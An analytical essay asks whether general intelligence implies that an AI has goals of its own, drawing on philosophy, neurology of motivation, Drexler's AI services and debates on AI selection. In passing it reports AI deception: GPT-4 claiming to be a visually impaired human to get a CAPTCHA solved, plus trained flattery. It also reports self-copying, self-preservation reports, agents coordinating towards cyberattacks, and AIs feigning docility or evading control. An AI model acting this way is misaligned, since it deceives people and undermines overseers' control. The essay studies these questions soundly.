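Dennett wrote mainly about meaning rather than goals. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* calls his strategy surprising, because he accepts that a computer's thoughts get their meaning from its designer and argues that human thoughts have only derived meaning too. If the same comparison is applied to goals, either human goals are not really our own, or a goal can be one's own despite coming from outside. The second is far easier to believe, and it fits how people ordinarily talk. They would say that a woman's love of music is her own even if she loves it because her father taught her to.

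Someone could object that engineers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and that deliberate design makes a goal belong to somebody else. The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case that tests this. A goddess, Diana, knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants in thirty years. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, quotes Mele's description of the adult Ernie as mentally healthy and a reliable deliberator, with no compelled or coerced attitudes.

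Mele uses the case in an argument about free will, starting from the premise that the way Ernie's zygote came about keeps him from being free or morally responsible. If an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe does not differ from Ernie's in any way that matters, then nobody in such a universe is free. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the comparison between designed and ordinary origins. Mickelson suggests that the real reason Ernie is not free is that he did not create himself, which would apply to everyone else.

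The case is useful here even if none of them is right. Suppose Diana's plan is for Ernie to open a bakery. He has dreamed of it since he was a boy, has saved for years, and would go ahead even if Diana lost interest. He may not deserve credit for his ambition, but it would be odd to say that only Diana wants the bakery. So a goal can be someone's own even if another being planned it, at least in the sense that matters for predicting and explaining what that person does. The people who train an AI system have far less foresight than Diana, so it is even harder to argue that all the system's goals must really be its trainers' goals.

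Jaeger could accept all of this and still say that Ernie's goals are his own, whoever arranged his conception, because Ernie is alive and maintains himself. On his view, Dennett's robot would still have no goals of its own. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger says that an internal drive comes "for free" with self-construction, and that nothing is good or bad for something that doesn't have to work to keep existing. This position is better than the argument from outside origins, and Mele's case doesn't count against it.

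Whether a machine's goals could be its own depends on what "own" means. If it means that things can go well or badly for the system, a bacterium is a better candidate than AlphaZero, because it can die, while AlphaZero has nothing at stake. Jaeger may be right about computers in this sense. But if a system's own goals are whatever guides its choices, AlphaZero is the better candidate, because it plans and a bacterium does not. Jaeger has not shown that goals of this kind require self-maintenance.

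The own-goals claim, as defined at the start, is about whether goals guide behavior, and the biological argument doesn't rule out an artificial general intelligence whose goals do. Someone who follows Jaeger, or agrees with Searle that running a program is never enough for a mind, will require more than that before calling a goal real.

### What Jaeger expected of language models

In 2023 Jaeger also predicted that language models would remain narrow tools. He wrote that algorithms could not compete with people at tasks that require common sense, a change of perspective or dealing with ambiguous information. He expected them to do well only at well-defined tasks such as chess, scheduling or filling in missing text.

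These predictions have held up poorly. The software projects that AI agents now complete are rarely well defined. A user might ask an agent to make a slow website faster without specifying which of several thousand files matter or how much faster it needs to be. Roli and colleagues had claimed that mathematical discovery depends on insights that no algorithm can have. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and those proofs are valid whether or not the systems had what Roli and colleagues would call an insight.

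By July 2026 Jaeger had changed his emphasis. On Brain Inspired, he granted that current AI often behaves intelligently, if intelligence means solving problems, but said it lacks judgment because programmers have to supply its values. He described this argument as being about the machines' design, not an empirical one. He also said that the models had lately been plateauing, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly.

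A machine's performance cannot refute an argument that does not depend on observations. But in 2023 Jaeger had used the argument to predict performance, reasoning that algorithms lack agency and must therefore lack general ability. Given the broad competence of current systems, he must accept either that algorithms have agency or that general ability does not require agency in his sense. He would presumably accept the second, and his position would then count against the implication claim. If machines can learn and solve problems across a wide range of fields without wanting anything, general intelligence does not imply having goals.

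### Real goals and dangerous behaviour

Jaeger concludes that an AGI pursuing its own ends outside human control is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry instead about deceptive and harmful uses of narrow AI. His concern about misuse is reasonable, but the lack of real goals, in his sense, would not make a machine safe. A chess program can win without wanting anything, and a machine without any drive to survive might still prevent people from switching it off if its planning procedure favoured actions that kept it running long enough to finish a task.

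Calderonio describes an early test of the language model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, in which it had to get past a CAPTCHA, an online puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The testers suggested hiring someone through a service for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a human with a vision impairment. The worker believed this and solved the puzzle. Calderonio denies that GPT-4 acted at all, partly because the testers had prompted it along the way.

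How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what it is likely to do and whether people can stop it. The traits Ngo describes are relevant to all three. A system is harder to control if it plans over long periods and adapts when someone blocks its first attempt, and engineers can test for such behaviour without settling whether the system really wants anything. That question matters more for deciding whether the system can be harmed and who is to blame for what it does. Calderonio argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon remains responsible if it kills the wrong person, because he chose to activate it.

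## Patients who keep their intelligence and lose their drive

Healthy adults both solve problems and start projects unprompted, so observing them cannot show whether these are one capacity or two. The implication claim would be hard to defend if a person could lose all her goals and keep her general intelligence. Neurologists have described patients who come close to this, and others whose intelligence became much less useful to them after damage to the parts of the brain that assign value to outcomes.

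### People who act only when someone prompts them

People with auto-activation deficit largely stop acting on their own initiative. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines the condition as a loss of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically say that their minds are empty between prompts. The cause is damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start movements and connect strongly with the frontal lobes.

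*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who became extremely inert after poisoning injured their brains. Scans showed damage on both sides, mainly in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. The patients had little or no trouble moving, and their intellectual capacities were normal. The inertia lifted when someone stimulated them.

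Three patients are very few, but other doctors have seen the same thing. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) retells the case of a 19-year-old Corsican woman with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning for a short rest, and she was still there after sunset. Another time, she got severe sunburn on a beach because she didn't move when the shade of her umbrella did. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he kicked only when his daughter dived in after him.

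Habib's own patients included a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his basal ganglia, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question, then answer briefly and sensibly. In seven years he never began the conversation. His memory was intact and his general intellectual functioning was high.

If the office worker had this condition, she could perhaps write Friday's report with her manager beside her, but she would not start it alone or seek a promotion. She could still pursue a goal someone gave her and work through the smaller steps it required. These cases are therefore relevant to whether intelligence needs goals of its own, but they do not show that a mind can solve problems without any goal.

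Patients with no goals of their own at all are also hard to find. The professor occasionally taught and went to board meetings, and said he did things "just because I ought to", so a sense of duty still guided some of his choices. One of Laplane's early patients felt an absolute need to count until reaching a multiple of nine, which nobody had asked for. A retired police officer whom Habib examined is closer to a counterexample to the strict implication claim. He made no plans, expressed no desires and never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any.

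### Why a reward no longer leads to action

Rewards may no longer matter to these patients, or they may still matter but no longer make them act. *Disconnecting force from money* investigated this in 13 people with auto-activation deficit, who squeezed a hand grip. In the instructed condition, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the incentive condition, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweating and roughly indicates emotional response.

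The comparison group was 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. This was a demanding comparison because Parkinson's often causes apathy too. The two groups followed instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the money, but only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the amount at stake. Healthy people squeeze harder for more money even when they cannot report how much is on offer, according to *How the brain translates money into force* (2007).

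The patients with auto-activation deficit could therefore produce the force and seem to have registered the value of the money, but the value did not affect how hard they squeezed. This makes it less certain that they had lost their goals. A skin response is weak evidence of wanting something, since people also sweat when they are merely alert. If it does reflect wanting, the patients may still have had preferences that led to action only when someone prompted them.

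A drug can sometimes restore the connection. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became profoundly apathetic after strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving house he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His verbal and performance IQ were in the normal range.

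KD played a game in which a light changed from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target when it turned green. The faster he looked, the more money he won, but looking too early cost him 10 pence. Eye movements take about a fifth of a second to start, so a player could win a large prize only by guessing when the green light would come. Healthy players took this gamble on 42 per cent of turns and KD on 8 per cent. He then took a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, a chemical involved in responding to rewards. An hour later he began gambling more, and in the last 100 turns he gambled on 43 per cent of them.

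After taking the drug, KD made 4.2 successful guesses for every early mistake, up from 0.4 before, so he had not simply become impulsive. Six healthy players who repeated the game without the drug gambled about as often as before, so practice is unlikely to explain the change. Longer treatment with another drug that acts on dopamine receptors made KD more motivated and sociable. He is only one patient, but the drugs seem more likely to have restored his interest in using his abilities than to have given him new ones.

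### How much of the intelligence survives

"Normal intelligence" in these reports may mean less than it seems to. The professor did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person is told whether each choice is right and has to work out the sorting rule from that. This test comes closer than a vocabulary test to measuring how well someone learns in an unfamiliar situation. The professor had not found the first rule after 50 attempts, and the police officer was moderately impaired on the same test.

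The examiner also supplies much of the initiative the patients lack. She chooses the problem, tells the patient to begin and, as Scientific American reports, may have to keep urging him on. A good score under these conditions shows that the patient can still reason with help, but not that he could notice a problem himself or work on it for a month.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows a patient whose loss of drive was much harder to separate from cognitive impairment. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke, he didn't speak or do anything unless someone stimulated him. He also had serious problems with memory and with executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and keep track of rules.

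| LD's test | Typical score | 15 months after the overdose | 36 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about abstract patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Recalling words without hints | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Naming the rule behind a set of sorted cards | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding correct ways to sort cards | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Producing words that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |

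Between the two dates, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He began choosing films and going shopping, but still depended on others for anything that needed complicated planning. His memory and his ability to name rules hardly changed. The two scores that rose most were on tests that required him to keep producing ideas by himself, so lack of drive may have caused some of his earlier difficulty.

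Habib describes the opposite pattern of recovery in a travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the frontal lobes. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered over 12 months, but his inertia remained as severe as before. Riveros and colleagues explain such differences by separate circuits through the basal ganglia, with the lower parts more involved in motivation and the upper parts in cognition. LD's damage fits this explanation because it was mostly in the upper parts.

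Neurologists disagree about whether motivation is a separate system. Laplane thought that damage to the basal ganglia leaves the frontal lobes underactive, so that thought and action both stop. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients with inertia and preserved intellect and found reduced metabolism in the front of the brain in all of them. On this account, the patients' reasoning is intact but unused. Habib thinks that they have lost the ability to turn emotion into action. The salesman's case is good evidence for Habib's view, because general underactivity should have kept the salesman's reasoning poor as well. On both accounts, a person can keep abilities that he no longer uses unprompted.

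Such clean cases are unusual. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reported abulia, a general loss of initiative, in only 28 per cent of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus, the part affected in the professor, and in 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus. Habib says that disorders of motivation usually come with other problems, such as poor memory or attention. Doctors are probably more likely to publish a case in which a brilliant professor loses only his drive than one in which drive and intelligence decline together. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often patients lose drive without losing intelligence, but they still show that it can happen.

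### EVR, who passed the tests and failed outside them

The patient known as EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant when surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on his frontal lobes. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. When Eslinger and Damásio described him in 1985, he had been behaving abnormally for eight years. His measured intelligence was superior, so people thought he was faking his problems.

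Meanwhile, EVR had left his job to go into business with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost all his savings, as Loring and Meador (2006) recount in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. Several later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that choosing a restaurant could take him hours because he discussed the seating plan and menu of each one.

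EVR's problem was almost the opposite of the professor's. He had plenty of projects, but he chose bad ones and could not manage them. He also got a perfect score on the Wisconsin test that the professor failed. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues therefore designed a task more like the decisions he got wrong, and reported it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994).

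Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but some cards also carry a penalty that the player cannot predict:

ten cards from a high-paying deck = $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250

ten cards from a low-paying deck = $500 − $250 = +$250

The 44 healthy players and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain tried all the decks and gradually moved to the low-paying ones. EVR and six people with similar damage kept going back to the high-paying decks. After a large penalty they avoided a deck for a few turns, as everyone else did, but then they returned to it. EVR did no better when he repeated the task a day, a month or six months later.

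Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were too fond of rewards or too indifferent to punishment. In another version of the task, where punishment came immediately and the reward came later, the punishment influenced the patients more than the reward did. This suggests that they neglected later consequences, whether good or bad. Earlier work had shown that such patients could describe the likely results of an action as well as other people could. Bechara and colleagues suspected that the patients could imagine a future outcome but did not feel it as good or bad enough to affect their choice.

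If so, motivation helps people use their intelligence. Someone comparing restaurants can always find another fact to consider, and she stops because the choice matters only so much to her. But the standard she uses to rank the options need not be a goal of her own. EVR might have managed well if a friend had told him to pick the cheapest place within ten minutes, just as he did in the laboratory, where other people set the problem and its limits.

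Some of EVR's trouble may also have come from his thinking rather than his motivation. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage produce fewer workable solutions to open-ended problems, such as finding a flat or planning savings, and have difficulty imagining the future. They also note that damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can impair performance on the card game. The damage does not make every decision worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* assessed 17 patients with damage in this region and found some improvement. EVR's history therefore supports a link between motivation and practical intelligence but doesn't show how much of his failure that link explains.

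### Abilities that came before the injury

All the patients described here grew up with ordinary drives. The professor learned his subject because it interested him, and his later answers drew on decades of motivated work. His case therefore shows that an adult can keep much of their problem-solving ability without starting projects of their own. It doesn't show whether a mind could acquire general ability without ever having pursued anything, and that question is the basis of a separate argument for the implication claim.

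A chat assistant that does nothing until someone types a message is a little like the professor waiting for his neurologist's first question. The analogy is limited, because strokes damaged the professor's working motivational system, and the assistant may never have had one. It is weaker still for AI agents, which can work for hours on a single instruction, whereas Habib's salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped. A person's inertia after a stroke shows that someone can have considerable intelligence and still wait to be prompted, but it cannot show whether an AI system has goals of its own.

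### Animals with drives and no general intelligence

Other animals show the reverse pattern. A rat looks for food, avoids danger and defends its young though nobody assigns it these tasks, but it cannot learn chemistry or keep accounts. Strong drives therefore do not require general intelligence. The implication claim is that general intelligence implies drives, so the rat is not yet an objection to it.

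Adam and colleagues cite experiments in which rats chose easier ways to get food after researchers disrupted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia that responds to rewards. Habib points to similar circuits in monkeys and humans, and believes that animals share a motivational system because species need one to survive. If he is right, the system that failed in his patients can work in a brain without general intelligence, and much human reasoning can survive its failure. That is easier to explain if drive and intelligence are separate systems that normally work together than if they are one capacity. People may have both simply because their ancestors had drives long before they could do science.

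## The case that human goals come from evolution and not from intelligence

The ancestors of humans had drives long before they had general intelligence, and natural selection produced both. Every general intelligence known before AI had evolved, so people's goals could come from their intelligence, from selection for survival, or from both. Because these two possible causes always occurred together, the known cases can't show which one produces goals, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the same way, if a doctor gives a new pill only to patients who also stay in bed, and they all recover, she can't tell whether the pill or the rest helped.

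| | Evolved by natural selection | Did not evolve |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | People, who have goals of their own | No known case before AI |
| No general intelligence | Rats, which have drives of their own | Calculators, which have none |

Natural selection is enough to explain the drives people share with rats, such as hunger and fear, and perhaps the ambitions that grow out of them. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that intelligence can produce goals too. Testing that directly would require a general intelligence that had not evolved.

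Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the writer Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos that four billion years of evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". All the examples in that history are evolved organisms, and Harari's claim already assumes the wish to survive. He also said that AI agents had shown in the last four years that they can acquire this wish. That would be direct evidence about machines, and the history of evolution does not strengthen it.

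Today's AI does not cleanly fill the empty place in the table either, because language models learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. Suppose a model acts as though it wants to survive. Someone who thinks intelligence always brings goals would have been certain of this, while someone who thinks goals come only from selection, or from copying creatures that underwent it, might have given it an 80 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which is very weak evidence for the first view. A broadly capable model that clearly had no goals of its own would be far more informative, because it would refute the claim that intelligence always brings goals.

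Evolved drives and reasoning are hard to separate even within one person. An office worker who saves money may have reasoned that it would help with almost anything she might want later, or she may just feel safer with money in the bank. Richard Ngo points out that evolution gave people many useful short-term drives, including a drive for power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. It was enough that many individuals made a slightly better tool or explored a little farther.

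### General ability without a single mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that biological assumptions have also entered technical work on AI. As Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes it, researchers who wanted to avoid treating AI as human modelled it as a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

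This leaves out human values and human limits. But the model began as an idealised description of a human decision maker, and it still gives intelligence the role that a mind has in an animal, which is to guide one individual through the world. Drexler contrasts evolved systems with engineered ones in a table, whose main rows are these:

| | Evolved systems | Engineered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Distinct organisms | Systems of components |
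| Source of new capabilities | Incremental evolution | Research and development |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Doing the intended job well |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Existing without interruption | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

An animal that stops existing for a week is dead. A program, as Jaeger also pointed out, doesn't have to do anything to persist.

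John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. Drexler answers that this is weak support for treating AI systems as rational agents, because a system can meet the conditions trivially. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once has no opportunity to be inconsistent. A translator that turns each French sentence into an English one also meets them, however much it knows about the world. He is right that we cannot infer from the theorem whether a system cares about anything beyond the sentence it is translating.

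His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems in which each performs a task and only the whole collection has general ability. The collection has to include a service that develops new services, since a fixed set of skills would fail in unfamiliar fields. If a historian needed to date manuscripts and no existing service could do it, the development service would gather examples, train a model and test it. No component would need a goal of its own that continued from one customer to the next.

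Drexler suggests a car that drives to wherever its passenger chooses. Suppose a ball rolls into the road ahead:

1. One service predicts what will happen next, including that a child may follow the ball.
2. Another predicts the result of each thing the car could do. Braking would make the passenger a few seconds late, and swerving would bring the car close to a cyclist.
3. A third predicts how far people would approve of each result, and rates braking highest.
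4. A simple program carries out the option with the best rating.

The predictors could contain more knowledge than any person has, but each only returns answers to questions. The car as a whole is still an agent, but its goal comes from the passenger and ends when she gets out. The example therefore shows how a system could pursue an assigned goal without having goals of its own.

Drexler argues that a large collection of such services need not amount to one powerful agent, as some researchers have assumed. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and services can compete or criticise each other's proposals. A translator that always gives the same output for the same input cannot negotiate with other services or adapt to their plans. Drexler denies only that general ability has to take the form of a single agent. He concedes that people could combine services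 into one, and that one might emerge by accident, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors.

Events since 2019 have partly matched Drexler's forecast. He expected AI to automate AI research, and Estep (2026) reports in *Instrumental succession* that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. But much of AI's breadth has come in single models that can translate, program and plan, rather than in the collection of specialists Drexler expected. This doesn't show that a general system must exist continuously or have lasting projects.

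### What training selects for

One could reply that AI undergoes selection too, because training keeps what works and discards what does not. Drexler (2025) accepts this in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* and asks what the selection favours. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no copies of its genes, so traits that keep animals alive accumulate. Drexler notes that this process required an unbroken chain of DNA copying over billions of years, so everything else depended on self-preservation. In machine learning, selection acts on parts and methods. Training keeps connection strengths that reduce errors on its tasks, while researchers keep network designs that learn efficiently and data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of this normally rewards a system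 for its own survival. Even a bad intermediate version of a network helps determine the next adjustment, whereas an animal that fails to reproduce passes nothing on.

Drexler compares AI to domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle for milk and docility, traits of little use in the wild, and developers favour systems that people find useful and pleasant. He expects this to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task or a role. He does not consider this safe. Social media companies optimised their feeds for engagement, and the feeds worked as intended but also encouraged addiction and polarisation.

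Language models complicate the comparison because their training text describes many people who want to live, gain power and carry out long plans. Models learn these patterns and can act them out. Drexler thinks such behaviour depends on context and is easier to change than a drive around which the whole system is organised. Estep similarly attributes reports of self-preservation in language models to imitation. Either explanation would make such behaviour weaker evidence for the implication claim, since a less intelligent model might imitate the same thing. But an imitated goal could still be the machine's own, since people also learn many of their goals from others.

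Estep also argues that current language models have no final goal. He says each user brings a goal, and the model holds goals only "as a river contains water". This describes users' tasks well, but Estep notes an exception, since developers design these models not to help with dangerous projects such as biological weapons. This refusal persists across users and may conflict with the current user's instructions. By the modest standard that AlphaZero meets, it is close to a goal of the model's own, although it has nothing to do with survival.

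Drexler argues that the burden of proof is heavier for someone who claims that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous, because he needs only some designs that stay under control. Exceptions would also refute the strict implication claim, though the weaker claim of a strong tendency could survive several. Selection for survival is only one possible cause of goals, so its absence doesn't rule them out. Drexler lists other causes, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) in an environment where the system acts over long periods. He calls agency that arises in these ways "contingent" because it depends on people's choices.

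### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that selection for survival will return once companies compete to develop AI. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. In his view, AI meets these conditions because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks infers that AI will evolve as animals did, and that the most selfish and dominant systems will spread. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* and then criticise it.

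Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced those instead. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if nobody directs the selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and AI development is far from the typical case on most of them. Engineers can predict some effects of a change before they make it. They can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a rival, whereas an animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents.

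Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated as long as people control their reproduction. People still decide which systems to develop and release, so today's systems are domesticated, though not necessarily safe. If an army selected AI for its ability to kill, for example, that AI would still be domesticated. Systems that began copying themselves without supervision would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among them could then be very dangerous. They add that feral systems might plan their own development, so even then their evolution would not be blind.

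A clever AI could also work out what its breeders wanted and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to do this, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, who has to explain that origin, but an AI could also become selfish by imitating people or by reasoning that survival helps with almost any task. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside the second possibility, called instrumental convergence. That omission matters more in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a popular version of the article, which says the one crucial detail is whether a superhuman computer evolved by natural selection. That detail is crucial to an argument about selection, but a machine could be dangerous for other reasons.

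The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels have since argued that even domestication may fail. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what to select and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think breeding AI differs from breeding animals because farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control, such as milk yield, while developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI deceive them. Imperfect control would also favour AIs that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

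Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will increasingly have to judge AI by its behaviour, which can hide rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, though they say evolution had not produced this behaviour. Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but an AI, unlike a dog, might work out what it is being tested for.

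This dispute is mostly about what people will build and whether they can keep control of it. Both sides think the public debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out. Müller and colleagues use the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects, to show that an organism can exploit others without being intelligent. If their warning proved correct, AI would become selfish because selection had favoured selfishness. This would support the view that such goals come from selection, and would not rescue the implication claim. In their argument, intelligence mainly gives AI the ability to escape, which is different from the desire to escape.

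### Drives are not the only goals

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across situations and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to survive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He believes that no AI system built so far has goals of the evolved kind, and that a language model would sit idle forever if nobody asked it anything.

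The distinction is useful, but it leaves out much of what people call goals. The office worker wants a promotion that she doesn't need to survive and would give up for a better job elsewhere, yet the wish is her own. A machine could lack every evolved drive and still have a goal like hers. It could have one even if it were idle between prompts, since the professor with auto-activation deficit also waited for his neurologist's questions and still had a sense of duty.

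Boudry also writes that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. But training can produce an objective that nobody chose, as in the red doors example. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that recent agents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Boudry would probably say that these agents only appear to have goals. If so, the dispute is about what counts as a real goal, which the evolutionary argument cannot settle.

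Boudry's treatment of deception has a similar difficulty, because training can also reward deceptive answers. A moth with false wing markings deceives birds without intending to, because moths with better markings leave more offspring. Boudry says that a language model has nothing comparable at stake, since its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. Yet developers train models on which answers people approve of, so a pleasing falsehood can make similar answers more likely in later versions. This favours a habit of flattery rather than the survival of any one model, much as selection spreads the moth's genes although each moth soon dies.

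### Whether agency needs its own training

Moravec's paradox is that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. Computers could beat grandmasters at chess while robots still struggled to fold a towel. The usual explanation is that evolution refined vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort. Ngo applies this to goals. He argues that human desires are ancient and deeply ingrained, so it may be easier to build AI that does scientific research than AI that shares those desires. He uses this to support his view that agency develops only where training selects for it. An AI that only answers questions might be like the human visual system, which does sophisticated work without having goals of its own.

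Moravec's paradox is a rule of thumb, and a trait's age is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to build. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has something like a drive, even though it has no brain. But it takes skill to pursue a goal for months, through setbacks and changes of plan. The paradox gives some reason to expect that engineers would have to train machines for this kind of persistence, but much less reason to expect that a capable machine would have no simple goals.

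Ngo also argues on the other side that people developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended world, and that AI might have to learn in a similar way. In 2019, Drexler had called it plausible that general learning ability requires such experience, since human intelligence, the only known example, arose from it, but he argued that human-like skills do not bring human-like goals. Researchers have made agents "curious" by rewarding them for seeking novel situations, and the resulting skills can serve limited tasks. Curiosity need not lead an agent to form a life plan, but an agent that pursued goals throughout its training might keep some lesser ones afterwards.

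One objection is that nothing can acquire general ability without pursuing goals. If so, it hardly matters that human goals came from evolution, because any other route to general ability would produce goals too. Nate Soares makes a related claim in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Someone in the discussion objected that he could devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that his example shows a planner can lack one particular want, but doesn't show it can plan without wanting anything.

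A different kind of reply is that developers now build agents on purpose. This is true of the industry, and it makes the own-goals claim easier to believe, because people are already combining broad ability with the skills needed to pursue goals. But if a company trains a model to work towards a goal for days, the model's persistence does not show that intelligence alone would have produced it. Estep's main thesis is also about what people will do. He argues that companies protect their models, improve them and acquire resources for them, so AI could gain the advantages of self-preservation even if only people wanted it to have them.

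### Scientist AI

Bengio is trying to build an AI without goals of its own, which would be impossible if the strict implication claim were true. He has said that one can imagine machines with "no self, no goal for themselves", according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero wants its system, Scientist AI, to explain and predict events without trying to influence them.

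LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) attributes unwanted goals in current AI to training it to imitate human writing and rewarding it for answers that people approve of. Both are features of the training method, so Bengio agrees with Drexler that goals need not come with intelligence, but he is more worried that the usual way of building AI produces them anyway.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to change both parts. They would first label the training data by source. If someone writes online that he would do anything to stay alive, the data would record that a person wrote this at a certain time and place. The system would then treat the sentence as evidence about people, and would have to explain it rather than learn to continue it. From such records the Predictor, the central component,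 would estimate how probable a statement y is in a context x:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, and P is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign given the same data and starting assumptions. For a hard question, another component could generate intermediate statements, such as proof steps, for the Predictor to evaluate.

The other change is never to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If developers rewarded a system whenever such a forecast came true, it could learn to cause the events it predicted. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor only to fit a fixed set of data, so a self-fulfilling forecast would bring it no reward. It could still predict that its own answer would cause a panic, but it would have no incentive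 to cause one.

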